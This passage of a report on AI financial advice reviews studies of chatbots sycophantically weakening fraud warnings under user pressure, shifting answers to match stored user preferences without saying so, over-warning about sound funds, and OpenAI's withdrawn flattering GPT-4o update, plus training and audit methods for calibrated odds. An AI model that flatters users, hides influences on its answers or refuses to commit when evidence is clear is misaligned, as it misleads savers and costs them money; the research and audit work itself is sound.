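The warnings also grew stronger when the user asked in a third message for a specific reason not to invest, and weaker when the user expressed strong feelings and asked what it would take to win the model's support. Warnings were already more likely because the user had opened every conversation by asking for the main risks or red flags, which a saver who writes "tell me it will come back" does not do.

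Powdthavee gave 1,201 US adults the same advisory role as the models, with one investment each. Of those who saw a suspicious investment, 13% to 14% endorsed it, whereas none of the models did in their first replies. Under pressure, 16% to 26% of people said they had stopped warning the investor, depending on the type of fraud and the opening message. The models stopped in 0% to 8% of conversations. The gap may be smaller than this, because when GPT-4o graded what people advising enthusiastic investors had written, only 4% to 12% were judged to have dropped their warnings. The participants were laypeople, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would fare against professional advisers.

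A company's instructions can weaken an assistant's warnings. Powdthavee ran a further 1,920 conversations with four of the models, and in one condition told them to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm. Their warnings to enthusiastic users were 0.44 points weaker than without instructions, although every reply still contained a warning. Companies can also train a model to be warmer, but this experiment did not test that.

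### Warning too much

An assistant can score well on fraud tests by treating every investment as suspicious. In Powdthavee's experiment, the models endorsed the ordinary low-risk funds 44.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for people.

The models' warnings about these funds were close to zero on average, so the 44.1% does not mean that they raised an alarm about the rest. GPT-4o, which graded the replies, was told not to count one as an endorsement if it advised the user to consult a professional first, so many of the other replies were probably just noncommittal. The count also depends on the grader. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded 250 replies about all kinds of investment, it found endorsements in 20.0%, compared with GPT-4o's 3.2%. The models may therefore have endorsed more of the sound funds than the published figure indicates, and perhaps some of the frauds too.

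Refusing to commit when the evidence is clear is still a mistake, as hedging about an insured deposit would be. Powdthavee also points out that investors who hear too many false alarms may stop paying attention to warnings. Suppose 5 of every 100 investments that users ask about are frauds, and an assistant warns about all five. If it also warns about 5% of the sound investments, about half of its warnings are justified. If it warns about half of the sound ones, fewer than one warning in ten is justified, so users who learn to ignore the warnings will usually be right.

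Too much caution can cost users money even if they never encounter a fraud. In the simple model, $100,000 left in the fund for thirty years has a median final value of about $817,000, with a 10% chance of ending below $231,000. In a bank account paying 3%, it would grow to about $245,000. An assistant that scares a young saver away from the fund has probably cost them a lot of money, although nobody will report the loss.

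Powdthavee recommends that standards for AI advisers set a maximum level of warning for legitimate investments as well as a minimum for frauds. The Brier score already penalises forecasts for excessive caution as well as exaggeration.

### When the user's preferences are in the background

A user can influence an assistant without arguing with it. For *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at the AI company Writer compared open disagreement with background information about the user. They asked eight models questions with known answers about company accounts. In some tests, the user rejected the model's first answer and asked it to try again. In others, the user also proposed a wrong answer. A third version added invented details about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour, written to favour a wrong answer.

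The table shows the percentage of correct answers on FinanceBench, the simpler of the two sets of questions.

| Model | No pressure | User disagreed | User proposed a wrong answer | User's preferences favoured a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |
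| Average of all eight | 84% | 77% | 71% | 40% |

Disagreement lowered the models' accuracy somewhat, but the invented preferences lowered it far more. The extra length of the question can't explain this, because neutral background text hardly changed accuracy. The pattern was less consistent on the harder questions, which required the models to search for documents. On those questions, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 44% when the user proposed a wrong answer but was 66% with the contrary preferences.

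The models acknowledged the influence of the preferences in only 23% to 49% of their FinanceBench answers. When the same kind of information came from a memory tool, it usually reduced accuracy less, but GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models acknowledged its influence at most 2% of the time on the harder questions.

This matters for assistants that remember earlier conversations or can access someone's accounts. A saver might ask a neutral question about the next ten years when the assistant's memory contains a note that they "believe the market always bounces back". If forecasts shift as these answers did, the saver would get a more optimistic forecast with no indication of why.

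Zhao and colleagues also had a second model remove biased preferences before the main model answered. This raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49% to 67% and Gemini's from 24% to 61%, but both remained well below their scores without the preferences. Such a filter would need care in financial advice, because some preferences should affect the answer. A saver's dislike of risk is a good reason to recommend fewer stocks, but it does not change the chance that stocks will fall.

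### Why fraud may be the easier case

The two experiments seem to conflict on how easily users can sway AI models. One reason may be that the frauds were unusually clear-cut, since no legitimate fund earns 40% a year without fluctuating. Powdthavee also suggests that safety training may override a model's tendency to please users when the signs of harm are clear. A promise that the market will recover sounds harmless, so it may not trigger the same caution.

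A reversal about a fraud is also easier to notice than an exaggerated forecast. A model that moves from "this looks like a scam" to "go ahead" has plainly contradicted itself. If a model raises its estimate of the chance of a gain from 65% to 80% for a hopeful saver, it has exaggerated substantially, but both replies describe a gain as likely, and the eventual outcome would seldom reveal the exaggeration.

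Powdthavee's results only partly support this explanation. The models' first warnings were weaker for the less obvious frauds. Gemini also gave much weaker warnings than other models about the risky but legitimate investments, averaging 1.93 compared with Claude's 3.60. But user pressure did not weaken warnings any more for the less obvious frauds than for the blatant ones. All of these frauds were investments that no adviser should recommend, so they are much clearer cases than a broad stock fund's return next year.

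### A lifetime of following the advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests, most of which are not about frauds, by asking 1,000 US adults to write their own messages to an AI adviser. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend and how to invest. The messages were short and often vague. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* quotes a typical one, which asked where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that.

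The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22. Every year, each simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a message written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's. A second model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's investment returns and any job loss at random, and repeated the process with the new balances.

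The advice was mostly sound. Virtually all of the simulated people who followed it had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less. Nearly all of the simulated people came to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller share of their money in stocks after about 45. A third of the real respondents owned no stocks. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, as did the newer GPT-5.6 Terra in a July version of the paper.

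But GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. About 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%, and 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings a year or less, in line with a popular rule. When the researchers replaced people's own messages with a detailed one that set out the person's finances and the economic assumptions, only 9% of the recommended withdrawals were that low. The model's preference for withdrawals of 4% or less seems to have depended largely on how people asked.

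The advice also adjusted poorly to shocks. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about half too, even though many had savings to draw on. In the economists' model of good planning, spending hardly fell. Including the person's balances in the message made little difference, although the detailed message did reduce the cut. A newly unemployed user is probably frightened, and the assistant could have offered honest reassurance about the plan by working out how many months the savings would last.

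GPT-5.2's advice did very little to offset market movements. If rising prices increased stocks from 60% to 65% of someone's savings, its advice typically left them at about 65%. Real households reverse about half of such changes, according to earlier research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite. After a crash, following GPT-5.2's advice would at least keep people from selling in a panic. But the messages in the simulation depended on age, income and employment, not on recent market movements, so the results can't show how GPT-5.2 would answer someone who had watched their savings fall.

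### Different advice for different users

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, examined which details about a client affect the advice AI models give. They invented 1,000 clients and asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build a portfolio for each client from 20 products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' details and measured how much the predictions depended on each detail.

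In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and the length of the investment had only some influence, and income had little. The full version of GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. With web search, the models produced more diversified portfolios, but the GPT-5.4 versions also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

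This could be a serious weakness when savers are frightened. Someone who has just lost money may describe themselves as cautious, and a model that relies on that description would recommend bonds whether the money is for next spring or for retirement in twenty years. When the saver needs the money should matter more than their mood.

Newer models may do better. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 client profiles and asked them to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. Time horizon, along with risk tolerance, was a major influence on all three models' choices.

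The three models agreed on only 72.9% of the clients. ChatGPT and Gemini chose the most cautious portfolio for about half of the clients, but Claude did so for only 28%. Yet each model gave the same answer all five times for between 83% and 92% of clients. A saver who asks one assistant the same question again will usually get the same advice, which may make it seem more certain than it is. Asking a different assistant would be a better way to find out whether the answer is a matter of judgement.

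Researchers at the University of Georgia asked seven chatbots about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and a $300,000 investment, and found similar variation in their answers. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports that Claude recommended $37,500 in emergency savings, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots' average. For the investment, Gemini told users to consult a professional instead of giving an amount. All seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement. That agreement could reassure a worried retiree, but it probably reflects a rule that all seven had learned, and it is weak evidence of future returns.

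The Georgia researchers also varied the race and gender of the person asking. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for white men, and Meta AI gave women portfolios with fewer stocks. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the same model sometimes gives different answers to an identical profile.

Choukhmane and colleagues have stronger evidence on gender. They randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not mention the writer's gender. The female label alone lowered the recommended share in risky assets by 0.54 percentage points. Differences in what men and women had written lowered it by another 0.92 points for women. These gaps are small in any one year, but in the full simulation, advice based on women's messages left people with about 4% less wealth at 60. The gaps could reflect a reasonable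 guess about how much risk each user wants, but if so, the assistant should tell the user about that assumption.

### Fear and stated odds

None of these experiments measured whether an assistant gives different odds to a hopeful or frightened user. Powdthavee came closest by grading the strength of warnings. The grader also recorded whether first replies about the suspicious investments acknowledged probability, but the paper does not report those results. Zhao and colleagues measured whether answers were correct and whether the models disclosed that preferences had influenced them.

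The other studies recorded only what the models recommended, and their methods sometimes removed any uncertainty the models had expressed. Choukhmane and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and converted ranges to their midpoints, so advice to save 15% to 30% of income became 22.5%. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* coded only the first 11 characters of each reply, which was enough to identify the chosen portfolio.

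None of them directly tested fear, either. Powdthavee's users were keen to invest, and the invented clients in the portfolio studies had no stated emotions. The closest evidence comes from the July version of the paper by Choukhmane and colleagues, which compared the advice given to similar simulated people who sent different messages. When a message mentioned economic conditions, typically worries about inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in stocks.

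The researchers consider this a sensible precaution, and its effect on investments is small. The saver with $100,000 would move $2,000 out of the fund, at an expected cost of about $80 a year if the bank pays 3%. But someone can mention a recession calmly, and people who mention one may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the result can't show how a model responds to panic.

Researchers also cannot assume that fear would simply reverse the effects of enthusiasm. The obvious way for an assistant to please an enthusiastic investor is to drop its objections, but a frightened saver may want to hear either that the market will recover or that selling everything is the right decision. The caution that protected Powdthavee's investors from fraud could lead an assistant to agree too readily with selling, especially if it treats selling as the safe choice.

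## Training experiments: what makes a model overstate or admit uncertainty

Testing a finished assistant can show that it flatters investors or exaggerates its forecasts, but not why. To find the cause, researchers can train copies of the same model in different ways and compare them. Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so their results apply only indirectly to market forecasts.

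### Preference training step by step

Developers first train a model to predict text written by people, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then use preference training. In preference training, people called raters usually compare two answers to the same message and choose the one they like better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to score answers. If one answer scores g points higher than another, the predicted probability that a rater would choose it is 1/(1 + e^−g), which is 50% when g is 0 and 73% when g is 1.

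The assistant then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often PPO) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A simpler method called DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the raters' choices.

This last step can greatly magnify a slight preference for confidence. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that matches their choices scores the confident answer only 0.41 higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that sounded confident half the time now does so 98% of the time. If β is 0.5, it does so 69%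 of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a model can still end up sounding far more confident than its raters' choices would suggest.

### Do reward models favour confidence?

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached random confidence scores to copies of answers from a standard test set, either 7 to 10 out of 10 or 0 to 3. Reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without confidence scores.

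The copies were otherwise identical, so the quality of the answers can't explain the result. But the result doesn't directly measure the raters' preferences, because the data used to train reward models seldom includes explicit confidence scores. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to the scores, or they may have treated "10" as a high grade for the answer.

Leng and colleagues also asked assistants to rate their confidence before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, the trained versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions gave a wider range. The higher scores did not always mean worse calibration. In one test with a Llama model, ordinary preference training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 20.8 to 17.3 percentage points, probably because the share of right answers rose from 72% to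 76%. Accuracy has less room to improve in market forecasts, since training can make a model sound surer about next year's returns without making them easier to predict.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It might have been as ready to endorse a frightened saver's wish to sell everything as to promise that the saver's investments would recover.

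OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier company statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Such feedback can't reflect how a forecast turns out.

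OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

This is the best public evidence that user approval can mislead a developer in a real product. It can't show how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

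### Training a model to sound warmer

To isolate the effect of warmth, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself.

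The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They report that error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher in the warm versions, although the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The average increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, for example by writing "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

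Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. When a message combined a false belief with an emotion, their error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the original models'. "I've hardly slept, and I'm sure it will be back by spring" has both features, although a forecast can't be marked right or wrong the way a factual claim can.

To check whether any fine-tuning would do this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, which did worse on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

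Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated false beliefs, the instruction still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. A company that only writes instructions for someone else's model therefore has to check for this effect too.

### Do comfort and accuracy have to conflict?

The experiment shows that this way of adding warmth reduces accuracy, but other ways might not. The researchers trained the models to imitate warmly worded replies without separately encouraging correct answers. Their definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate feelings may start to validate beliefs too. The cold replies also differed from the warm ones in directness as well as friendliness.

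Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that kindness and honesty often conflict in the human conversations models learn from, and that training on one therefore weakens the other. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they tested neither of these possible remedies. They do not claim that their findings apply to all training methods.

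An assistant can honestly reassure a saver whose plan is sound. But comfort and honesty conflict when a saver has no cash, needs $30,000 next spring and would be calmed only by a promise. Training can't remove that conflict, but a developer can decide how the assistant responds. It could acknowledge the fear, give the odds and suggest moving the money, even if raters would have preferred the promise.

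### Rewards for honest confidence

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs to preference training. The first retrained the reward model to give higher marks for high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and for low confidence on answers they had rejected. The second left the reward model alone. It removed the confidence score from each answer, worked out the reward without it, and then added

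2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A confident answer therefore gains if it is better than average and loses if it is worse.

On the common-sense questions, the first repair reduced the Llama model's calibration error to 12.1 points and the second to 4.6, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model's confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. With the second repair, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only about 58% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the improvement must have come from lowering confidence in general.

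The second formula also isn't a proper scoring rule. The bonus changes linearly with confidence, so a model that predicts its answer will be above average maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence. The formula also rates answers using the reward model's scores, so if raters like promises of recovery, it would reward confidence in those promises.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, scored confidence against the truth instead. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence, q. It earns 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on q. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports q = p, its expected reward is

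p − p(1 − p) = p².

The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. It can't gain by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, because the reward for that is exactly zero. It could gain this way under some other proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score. Under that rule, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, which is lower than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

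The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would face different degrees of uncertainty. For comparison, they trained another copy whose only reward was a point for each right answer.

| Training | Right answers, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right answers, six other question sets | Calibration error |
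|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Point for a right answer only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The ordinary reward seems to have trained the model to report near-certainty every time, since its calibration error almost exactly matched the share of questions it got wrong. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. It also made confidence more informative: right answers ranked above wrong ones in 69% of random pairs, compared with 50% under the ordinary reward.

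The remaining error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is large, so a developer who wants calibrated answers about money should train on money questions and not rely on skill carried over from trivia. Gao and colleagues showed that such fine-tuning can change a model's financial forecasts.

### Making the wording match the model's confidence

Many replies express doubt in words, and a model that gives a calibrated percentage when asked can still sound too certain in its prose. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and found that most relied on prompting and used only numbers. They also tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%.

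They also point out that people hedge for reasons other than doubt: to be polite to someone of higher status, or because the consequences are serious, as with poor financial decisions. A model trained on human writing may therefore say "you might want to reconsider" even when the arithmetic is certain, and a saver could mistake the politeness for doubt.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how well a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They estimated this confidence by having the model answer each question 20 more times and checking how often the new answers supported each claim in the original reply. Another model rated how decisively the original reply stated the claim, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. For example, if 12 of the 20 new answers support a claim, confidence is 0.6. A flat assertion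 (decisiveness 1) then scores 0.6, and a hedge with decisiveness 0.65 scores 0.95.

The 16 models tested in the MetaFaith paper mostly matched their wording to their confidence poorly, and asking them to express uncertainty helped only a little. MetaFaith uses a language model to write more detailed instructions, which tell the assistant to consider how sure it is and show that in its answer. This improved how faithfully the models' wording reflected their confidence by up to 61% without retraining, and human judges preferred the resulting replies to a baseline in 83% of comparisons. The paper's ratings of decisiveness correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.67, so readers may not notice some of the measured improvement.

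However, a model's internal confidence is a poor guide to the market. If a model writes "the market will recover" in all 20 attempts, the measure treats it as fully confident and favours a flat assertion. The model has to include the odds in its claim, as in "the fund has a 65% chance of a gain". If repeated answers vary between 55% and 80%, the assistant has good reason to call the figure rough, but consistent answers don't prove that the estimate is right.

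*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that developers should train models to express uncertainty faithfully rather than stay silent when unsure. In the paper's simulation of a reasonably calibrated model that errs 25% of the time, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut errors to 5% would also suppress 52% of the correct ones.

They see two obstacles to training. Preference training tends to damage the confidence signals a model had beforehand, and fixed training examples go out of date. An example that teaches a model to say "I don't know" will teach it false doubt once it has learned the fact. Outdated examples are less of a problem for market forecasts, since training can't reveal next year's return.

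Yona and colleagues also answer the objection that users prefer confidence. They say their proposal does not cover creative writing, and that in a long answer the assistant can express doubt about one date or one line of code without hedging everything. This addresses users who are annoyed by constant hedging, but not those who would rather hear a promise. The experiments by Gaertig and Simmons are a stronger reply, because participants rated advisers who gave a probability above those who made a plain prediction, although the advice was about sports and not their own savings.

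### Written targets

Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave and reward replies that comply. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

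The new text also applies to requests for reassurance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will decide as the user's actual decision. For the saver, this means giving the odds, even unwelcome ones, and letting the saver decide whether to sell.

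Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One hard case is a saver who would feel better only if the model made a false promise, because some people would consider that promise caring.

A written guideline has little effect on a model if other training rewards outweigh it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI considered compliance with it, among other things, when setting rewards, but it still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI says that its current models do not fully meet the new version of the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026).

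### A training recipe for money questions

None of these experiments trained a model to forecast returns and comfort a saver at the same time, but together they suggest how a developer could try. The first step is to separate the parts of a reply that have a checkable answer from those that need a human opinion.

| Part of the reply | How to score it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and arithmetic, such as an insurance limit or a loan payment | Right or wrong, with a Brier penalty on stated confidence | Seconds |
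| Whether a plan survives a stated fall | Recalculate it | Seconds |
| Chance of a loss next month, or a range for the balance | Brier penalty for the chance, interval score for the range | One month |
| The same forecasts for next year | The same scores | One year |
| Forecasts for ten or thirty years | Simulated markets, and past returns without names or dates | Seconds, or decades for real outcomes |
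| Clarity and comfort | Raters | Minutes |

When the question already specifies the event, such as a loss by next December, the reward needs only the Brier penalty. RLCR's extra point for a right answer is useful when the model has to choose among possible answers.

Recent market outcomes alone would be a poor source of rewards. In the simple model, the fund has a 54% chance of rising each month, but in about one year in eight it rises in at least nine months out of twelve. An assistant trained on such a year would get higher rewards for saying 75% every month than for saying 54%. Adding hundreds of other stock funds would not help much, because most would have risen in the same months. The developer needs outcomes from many different years, and has to guard against the assistant remembering them.

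Simulated markets avoid both the wait and the memory problem. The developer could create thousands of markets with different true averages, show the model 81 years of returns from each, and score its thirty-year range immediately. Because the true average varies, the model would learn to allow for uncertainty in its estimate of that average. With the simple model's figures, an 80% range that ignores this uncertainty runs from $231,000 to $2.9 million and would contain only about 73% of outcomes. A range that allows for it runs from about $186,000 to $3.6 million. But a model trained this way also learns the designer's assumptions about markets, so the developer should vary those as well.

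To keep comfort from changing the odds, a developer could next settle the odds before drafting replies and require every draft to state them. Software would reject drafts that changed or left out the figures. Raters would then choose only between drafts with the same odds, so a draft could win by being kinder or clearer, but not by being more optimistic. By contrast, adding a comfort bonus to a Brier penalty would still reward exaggeration, as the Theory example showed.

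Raters could still favour a draft that made the bad news easy to miss. Before choosing, they should write down how likely each reply made a loss seem, and a draft should lose marks if their answers are far from the stated figure. They should also rate kindness towards the user separately from agreement with the user's belief, since the warmth experiment mixed the two. They should penalise vague self-doubt, blanket disclaimers and hedges on settled facts, but not a probability or a range.

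Raters lack hindsight, so they could also be shown a simulated outcome, drawn at random according to the odds. For the saver's fund over one year, 35 raters in 100 would read that it had lost money and then judge which reply they would have wanted. This would only partly correct the incentive, because an imaginary loss is less painful than a real one.

The practice messages should include the same finances described by a calm, a hopeful and a frightened user, and every reply should give the same odds. Some of the plans should fail. If raters see only savers with plenty of cash, the assistant may learn that they always like "your plan can take it" and say it to someone who needs $30,000 next spring and has no other money to draw on.

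## How to audit an assistant's confidence about money

A developer who has trained an assistant to give honest odds still has to check that it gives them to real users. An audit needs several tests, because an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could be consistent but inaccurate if it told every saver, whatever their mood, that a fund had a 95% chance of a gain when the real chance was lower.

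The four tests below check whether the assistant's odds stay the same when the user's mood changes, whether they match actual outcomes, whether the wording fits the odds, and whether readers understand the odds.

### The same facts in three moods

For the paired-prompt test, the auditor writes one set of facts, such as $100,000 in a broad stock fund and $60,000 in cash. Three imaginary savers with these facts, one neutral, one anxious and one hopeful, then ask how likely the fund is to lose value over the next year. The assistant may be gentler with the anxious saver, but it should give all three the same chance of a loss, about 35% in the simple model.

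Each conversation should last several turns, because an assistant may resist pressure once and then give in. In the second turn, the saver might write "I haven't slept, please tell me it's not that bad" or "my brother says it always bounces back". In the third, the saver asks for the odds again. The auditor also needs control conversations in which the saver only asks the assistant to repeat itself, to measure how much the odds it gives change without pressure.

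An audit needs more than one script for each mood. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which users swayed models more by stating an opinion in the first person than in the third. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy tests usually fix the number of turns and the wording of the pushback, although these choices can change the result.

The mood may also come from the assistant's memory. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a profile of the user. Placing the matching profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different person. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with a note in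 memory such as "believes the market always recovers". This is especially important because Zhao and colleagues found that model output often contains no mention of such notes' influence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction. An anxious saver who writes "I could lose money this year" is right, and the assistant should say so. If the saver then mentions needing $30,000 next spring, the assistant should change its advice, but the fund's chance of a loss is still 35%.

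To score the replies, the auditor has to separate tone from substance. Balani and Panda (2026) did this in *Reporting Under Pressure* with 480 AI reports on statistical results. When they asked for the strongest positive reading of a study that had reliably found no effect, the tone shifted in 90% of the reports, but the conclusion changed in none. An auditor could accept a reply to a worried saver that changed only in tone. But when the researchers asked for brutal criticism of a study that had found a real effect, 97% of the reports wrongly cast doubt on it. The study tested explicit instructions rather than users' moods, but its results show why an audit should look for unjustified gloom as well as unjustified hope.

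Suppose the auditor runs 30 conversations in each mood with the same set of facts, and the stated chance of a loss has a standard deviation of about 5 points across conversations. The difference between two moods has a standard error of 5 × √(2/30), or 1.3 points, so a shift of 4 points would be easy to detect. Testing 12 sets of facts in three moods would take 1,080 conversations.

The auditor must also count replies that give no odds. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain a probability when the user's wording is anxious. If an assistant gave odds to 90% of calm savers and 40% of frightened ones, comparing only the stated odds would miss that gap.

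### Forecasts against outcomes

The calibration test compares stated probabilities with what happens. It can use only forecasts that specify an event and a date, so "the market will recover" doesn't qualify. The share of an assistant's forecasts that are specific enough to check is also a useful result.

Suppose an assistant gives 200 events an 80% chance each, and 140 of them (70%) happen. If the events are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 10-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of overconfidence.

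Now suppose that the forecasts concern 20 stocks in each of 10 months, and that each event is a stock avoiding a large fall that month. Stocks tend to fall together, so the events within a month are correlated. A correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated, and 1 would mean that all 20 happened or none did. For N events in groups of m with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

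With a correlation of 0.2, this is 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 42. The standard error rises to 6.2 points, so the same 10-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. A well-calibrated assistant could easily produce a gap that large by chance.

Adding more stocks hardly helps, because one month counts for at most 1/ρ independent events, which is five here, however many stocks the auditor includes. Ten months therefore count for at most 50, and the gap would reach at most 1.8 standard errors. Adding months helps much more. With 20 stocks a month, the auditor would need 16 months for a gap of two standard errors and 48 months for the original 3.5. If each forecast covered a whole year, the auditor would need 16 or 48 separate years.

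This problem can be easy to overlook in a company's records. If 10,000 users ask in the same week whether the market will be higher in a month, the log contains 10,000 forecasts of a single outcome.

An audit that covers too few periods can also rank an overconfident assistant above a well-calibrated one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that when many questions depend on one shared event, a forecaster who bets everything on that event has a good chance of topping the ranking. Suppose a saver's fund has a 65% chance of a gain each year, and one assistant says 65% while another always says 90%. In a one-year audit, the overconfident assistant gets the better Brier score whenever the fund rises, which is 65% of the time. It still scores better 26% of the time over ten independent years and 12% of the time over twenty.

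Auditors who can't wait that long can use past markets, but the model may already know the outcome. If it can search the web, it may find hints of the outcome even after its memory of events is removed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, the results were still about US politics, although the date had no such association until January 2021. Questions written afterwards also tend to leave out companies that have since closed, because the news stops covering them.

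### Wording against the model's own probability

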